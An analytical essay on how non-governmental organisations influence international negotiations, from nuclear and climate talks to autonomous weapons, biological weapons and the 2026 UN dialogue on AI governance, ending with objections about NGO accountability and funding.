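NGOs can get international bodies to take up questions that powerful governments would rather avoid. In 1992 international associations of doctors, lawyers and peace campaigners launched the World Court Project, which sought a ruling on whether nuclear weapons are legal. Only certain UN bodies can ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion, so the campaigners lobbied delegates until WHO's assembly requested one in 1993 and the UN General Assembly did the same in 1994. Few governments had shown interest beforehand, and several nuclear powers opposed the idea. The court would probably not have taken up the question without the campaign, though its opinion has had no visible effect on any country's nuclear arsenal.

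Expertise is most useful when governments lack a fact they need. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, arranged with Soviet scientists to install seismometers near the main Soviet nuclear test site. This showed that the Soviet government would allow monitoring on its own soil, which many American officials had doubted it would ever do. But relations between the two governments were improving, and official monitoring might have followed within a few years anyway.

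Some groups draft whole treaties. NGO lawyers and scientists wrote a model convention banning nuclear weapons, which the UN circulated in 1997 at Costa Rica's request. Twenty years later, states negotiated a much shorter ban that left out the model's detailed inspection system. The draft may have sustained interest in a ban, but it did not determine the treaty's text.

Small delegations often need legal advice more than campaign slogans. In the early 1990s, FIELD, a London NGO, advised an alliance of small island states, which submitted the first draft of a climate protocol in 1994. Rising seas threatened the islands, so they would have demanded deep emissions cuts even without outside help. FIELD's lawyers more plausibly affected how early and how precisely they made that demand. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required much smaller cuts than the islands had proposed.

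When non-governmental organisations publish governments' positions, it is harder for those governments to say one thing at home and another in Geneva. During the November 2026 conference on autonomous weapons, Stop Killer Robots published its count under the title *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The title overstates support, because the count also included states that were merely open to negotiating. A campaign that monitors governments loses some of its authority when it exaggerates their positions.

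Domestic pressure can change a government's actions without changing its position. A petition by Dutch campaigners led the Netherlands to attend the 2017 talks on banning nuclear weapons, where it cast the only vote against the treaty.

NGOs also build tools that states lack. IBBIS, a Geneva organisation that grew out of the Nuclear Threat Initiative's work, offers free software for screening orders of synthetic DNA. Large gene-synthesis companies would screen orders without it, so it makes the most difference to small producers that could not afford to develop their own. The number of these producers that start screening would therefore be a better measure of its influence than the number of downloads.

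### Tracing one proposal at a time

Betsill and Corell (2001), in *NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations*, proposed a method for distinguishing an NGO's influence on a negotiation from mere agreement with its outcome. Using process tracing, the researcher follows a proposal from the NGO to the diplomats and into the negotiated text, drawing on several kinds of evidence, such as drafts, interviews and observation. At each step, the researcher also looks for other causes that would have been enough to produce the same result.

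Rietig describes a later version of the method that uses five indicators. Three concern the negotiations: how participants understand the issue, what is on the agenda, and what positions the key states take. The other two concern the procedural and substantive parts of the final agreement. The scale has no zero, so an NGO that tried and failed on all five indicators is rated as having low influence. Influence is medium if the NGO affected the negotiations, and high if its work can also be linked to the outcome.

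*A Comparative Look at NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations* (Corell and Betsill, 2001) applied the method to the talks on desertification and on the Kyoto Protocol. *NGO Diplomacy*, a book the two edited in 2008, added biosafety, whaling and forests. It explains the differences between cases by factors including how well NGOs coordinated, how much access they had, whether they had allies among key states, and whether other institutions covered the same subject.

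Down To Earth's *Limited agency*, a review of the book, reports that NGOs had moderate influence on the Kyoto Protocol. They had more success on forests, where they got governments to treat conservation as a matter of ecology and human rights as well as economics. In the whaling talks, environmental groups gained influence as scientists lost it, so more NGO influence does not always mean better-informed decisions.

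Rietig used a similar approach to study academics in the climate talks from 2009 to 2011. She observed 84 meetings, interviewed 13 academics and 21 government representatives, and surveyed 36 academics. The academics had the most influence when they reached a government before it had settled its position, and when they joined its delegation and could see the negotiating text. Rietig attended as a representative of the research organisations she was studying, so she had unusually good access but was not a detached observer.

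Process tracing can give a convincing account of one negotiation, but the final rating is still a judgement. The five cases in the book are also all environmental, and none involved weapons that a great power was determined to keep.

### Asking 400 organisations

For *NGO Influence in International Organizations*, Tallberg, Dellmuth and colleagues (2015) surveyed NGOs active in five organisations: the UN, its environment programme, the African Union, the Council of Europe and the Organization of American States. In 2011 and 2012 they invited a random sample of 900 of these NGOs and received 423 completed questionnaires, in which each group rated its own effect on policy from 1 to 10. They also interviewed 19 national and UN officials.

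One hypothesis is that NGOs give officials information they cannot easily collect themselves, in exchange for access to decision-makers. On this account, policies shift because the information favours the NGO's cause and officials can only partly filter out the bias.

The UN results fit this idea:

- **Information.** Groups that relied heavily on supplying expertise and stakeholders' views rated their influence about 2.3 points higher than groups that supplied neither, other things being equal.
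- **Access.** Moving from no opportunities for involvement to many added about 1.6 points. The equivalent figure was 3.3 points at the environment programme and 3.6 in the three regional organisations.
- **Staff.** Having more employees made no significant difference at the UN.
- **Public campaigns.** These made no significant difference at the UN either, and in the regional organisations they went with slightly lower influence, perhaps because groups with no way in turn to the public instead.

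The effect of information was less clear outside the UN. At the environment programme, information seemed to help mainly by improving access, and in the regional organisations the researchers found no reliable effect. Groups active in the early stages of UN policy-making also tended to report more influence, which agrees with Rietig's finding about timing.

The obvious problem is that the NGOs rated their own influence. Tallberg and colleagues found that groups that depend on membership fees, and so have a reason to exaggerate, did not rate themselves higher. But an optimistic respondent may overrate a group's information, access and influence, which would make the three look connected even if they were not. Causation could also run the other way, since officials may give more access to groups that already have influence.

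The finding on public campaigns may also not hold for rare campaigns on the scale of the one against landmines, because the survey measured the everyday work of hundreds of groups and one such campaign would hardly affect the average. The finding does suggest that a small organisation with good technical information should not assume it needs a mass movement.

### Why large NGOs take up some issues and ignore others

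The political scientist Charli Carpenter studied an earlier stage, when a cause either finds powerful supporters or disappears. In *Studying Issue (Non)-Adoption in Transnational Advocacy Networks* (2007), she asked humanitarian workers about children born of wartime rape, a group that human rights organisations had largely neglected. She concluded that this neglect came mostly from relations between networks of campaigners, such as those for children and those for women, and less from what happened inside any one network.

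*Explaining the Advocacy Agenda* (Carpenter et al., 2014) draws on focus groups with practitioners from organisations at the centre of the field. They named five kinds of factor that affect whether an organisation takes up an issue: the person promoting it, the organisation that might adopt it, the political context, the issue itself, and relations among the groups. When they judged particular causes, they relied most consistently on the last two. A group may therefore ignore a serious problem because it seems to belong to another organisation, or because the wrong people are promoting it.

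Carpenter argued on the blog Duck of Minerva that promoters must sell their causes to these central organisations, or "hubs", to succeed. Autonomous weapons are one of her examples. A few roboticists and philosophers set up a committee on the subject in 2009, but the issue became a major campaign only after Human Rights Watch took it up in 2012. In World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, she asked why campaigners had chosen a weapon that did not yet exist over depleted uranium or remotely piloted drones, which people said were already doing harm.

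Focus groups show how insiders explain their choices, which may differ from how they make them. Still, the findings suggest a particular difficulty for global catastrophic risks. An engineered pandemic, for example, has no past victims to give testimony. It is also partly a health issue and partly a disarmament issue, so health organisations and disarmament groups can each reasonably assume that the other is dealing with it.

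### Stop Killer Robots and the weapons convention

Campaigners have the strongest claim to have influenced the start of the autonomous weapons talks. Human Rights Watch called for a ban in November 2012, a coalition of campaign groups launched in April 2013, and the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to discuss the subject that November. But a UN human rights expert had also called for a moratorium, and France proposed the talks. Governments would probably have taken up the subject eventually, but they had little reason to act so quickly on weapons that few people had heard of.

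NGOs also shaped the way governments discuss these weapons. Article 36, a British member of the coalition, popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and delegations have argued about it ever since. However, the expert group's September 2026 report uses the standard of responsible human command, which military lawyers can fit more easily into existing practice.

It is harder to say how many governments changed position because of the campaign. Pakistan was the first to call for a ban, in 2013, but American drones were striking its territory at the time, so it had its own reasons. Many other supporters, such as Austria and Mexico, had already backed treaties on mines and nuclear weapons. The war in Ukraine has since made the danger visible without NGOs' help. The campaign probably led some sympathetic governments to commit publicly, but that is a smaller achievement than the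 count of 98 supporters suggests.

It has had little influence on the outcome so far. Days before the 2026 conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that a failure to act decisively would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". JURIST reported that American and Russian opposition then prevented a treaty mandate. Its influence is medium on Betsill and Corell's scale, with clear effects on the agenda and the language but little effect on what states have agreed.

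Betsill concluded from the climate talks that restricting NGOs' access need not reduce their influence. Rietig adds that this holds only for groups with enough contacts among the delegates to get around the restrictions. Stop Killer Robots had such contacts, so being kept out of the closed sessions may not have reduced its influence much. An NGO's argument seems unlikely to have changed Russia's position at three in the morning, though access might have mattered more for undecided states earlier in the week.

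### Outside experts and biological weapons

NGOs that work on the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) mostly supply knowledge rather than public pressure. In its account of the August 2026 session, the Nuclear Threat Initiative describes three roles for them: explaining new science in terms delegations can act on, developing practical tools for reporting and national laws, and helping delegations that have too few people to follow every subject.

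These descriptions of useful activity come from an organisation that does the work, and they do not show what changed as a result. Outside scientists, for example, have argued for years for a mechanism for reviewing science and have suggested how it could work, but governments had made their own proposals well before the present working group began. Without NGOs, governments would probably still be considering a proposal, though its design might be less practical. Technical advice cannot settle the dispute over transfer controls, because delegations understand the subject well and want different things.

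Earlier attempts had similar limits. In the 1990s the Federation of American Scientists ran a working group that supplied detailed ideas for verifying compliance with the convention, but the American government rejected the draft protocol in 2001. In 2021 Chinese and American academics and an international network of science academies completed biosecurity guidelines for scientists. China then promoted them among the parties, but the 2022 review conference did not endorse them.

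NGOs may have the most influence where outsiders are least likely to see it. A three-person delegation, for example, has no reason to announce that it adopted an expert's suggested wording. VERTIC, a London NGO, helps governments draft laws to implement the convention. A researcher could compare its drafts with the laws that parliaments pass, which would give better evidence of influence than counting briefings or side events and would concern enforceable rules.

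### What civil society asked of the AI Dialogue

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a clearer test, because civil society published its requests on 31 July 2026, more than five weeks before the co-chairs' summary appeared. Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) sets out the joint position of five coalitions. The table compares their main requests with the four areas where the co-chairs saw emerging agreement.

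| Request | Among the four areas? | Who else wanted it |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights throughout the life of an AI system | Yes | The EU, Australia and Uruguay, among others |
| Capacity to shape and govern AI, beyond access to it | Yes | Many developing countries |
| A role for groups other than governments | Yes, in general terms | The General Assembly, which had already provided for one |
| A "precautionary approach" as the baseline for developing and deploying AI | No | – |
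| Bans or moratoria on unacceptable uses, including AI that adds meaningfully to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats | No | – |
| Cooperation on holding companies liable for harm | No | – |

The three requests that succeeded all had government support, so they are weak evidence of NGO influence. The three that would have placed new limits on developers or states are missing. The full summary records many other opinions, but a request recorded there as one group's view has been heard, not yet agreed to. Some of the proposed bans had little chance because they concerned lethal force, and the Dialogue is not allowed to deal with military AI.

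Civil society may still have helped the successful requests, but nobody can trace which of the many written submissions affected the text. Both co-chairs attended a meeting straight after the Dialogue where participants asked for more transparency about how organisers use such contributions, according to Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). If the organisers published a draft and explained their changes, outsiders could at least see whether a submission had changed the text.

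The coalitions' other requests include help with visas, confirmation for people placed on the speakers' list, and two weeks' notice of changes to panels. Civil society is most likely to succeed with these requests because the secretariat could grant them without asking any government to accept a limit. In May 2027 it will be easy to check whether the secretariat has done so.

### Groups that work on catastrophic risk and AI safety

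There is little systematic evidence about these groups. Tallberg and colleagues did their survey before most AI safety organisations existed, and the main case studies cover environmental talks. The remaining evidence comes from a handful of individual episodes.

The research organisation METR provides the most traceable example of NGO influence. In 2023, when it was called ARC Evals, it promoted the idea that developers should commit in advance to particular safeguards once their models reach particular capabilities. Anthropic published the first such policy that September and thanked the organisation for its help. The British government asked other companies for similar policies before the Bletchley summit, and in Seoul 16 companies promised to write them. People at Anthropic were working on the same problem and might have produced a policy alone. But the idea moved from an NGO to a company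 and then to governments within about a year, with documents at each step.

The influence of public statements is harder to assess. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American NGO, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The president of the European Commission quoted it in her main annual speech that September. But its signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who already had easy access to world leaders. The NGO contributed by getting these rivals, as well as academics, to endorse the same sentence.

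A campaign for international "red lines" on AI clearly failed. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people and over 70 organisations called on governments to agree on them by the end of 2026, but no such agreement existed by early December 2026. The deadline was very short for a treaty, and the call may still have encouraged later requests for bans, such as those at the Dialogue. Its specific request and deadline at least allow outsiders to judge the result.

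This record suggests that safety groups have had more success with methods that companies and officials could use immediately than with limits that states had to agree on. The sample is small, though, and successful groups have more reason to publicise their part than unsuccessful ones.

### Objections to NGO influence

Lang's *NGOs, Civil Society, and the Public Sphere* describes a dispute between people who see the growth of NGOs as a revival of democracy and people who think it undermines representative government. Critics object that nobody elected NGOs. Defenders reply that NGOs do not vote in these forums and that many of the governments that do vote never won a free election either. This answers the objection to NGOs speaking and publishing, but it is less satisfactory when an NGO's lawyer writes a small country's position, because other delegations may not know whose ideas they are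 negotiating over. Governments could remove most of this concern by naming their outside advisers.

**The NGOs are mostly northern.** About 60% of the NGOs in Tallberg and colleagues' data had their headquarters in highly developed countries, where well under a quarter of the world's people live. The imbalance may be greater, since about half of the groups that declined the telephone survey cited a lack of resources. *NGO participation in global governance institutions* (2019) analysed 7,528 participants in 42 institutions and found that NGOs prefer institutions that offer them larger roles, whatever their home country's income or type of government. Southern groups therefore seem to want influence as much as northern ones do. Giving NGOs a larger role could attract more of them, but it would not cover their travel costs.

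**NGOs depend on donors.** Staff size made little difference in the UN survey, which is mildly reassuring, but donors can also decide which organisations exist. This is a particular concern in AI safety and biosecurity, where one American funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has supported a large share of the field. Ten groups that make the same recommendation may therefore represent fewer than ten independent judgements. Governments also fund NGOs, and a ministry can pay a group to campaign for the ministry's own policy, then present the campaign as public demand. Independent research does need funding, but diplomats need to know where it comes from, and most groups could easily publish that.

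**UN rules count business associations as NGOs.** About 16% of the UN groups in Tallberg and colleagues' data were profit-oriented. Non-profit groups that often worked with such organisations reported more influence, which may reflect broad coalitions or business's better connections. According to Down To Earth's account of one chapter of *NGO Diplomacy*, industry got NGOs to do its bidding in the biosafety talks of the 1990s. Shutting companies out would be a mistake, because they have knowledge that negotiators need. The UN climate talks admit business groups but put them in a separate constituency, so delegates can identify them. This label is of limited use unless delegates can also see who funds each speaker, because a company can pay a research institute or a charity to make its case.
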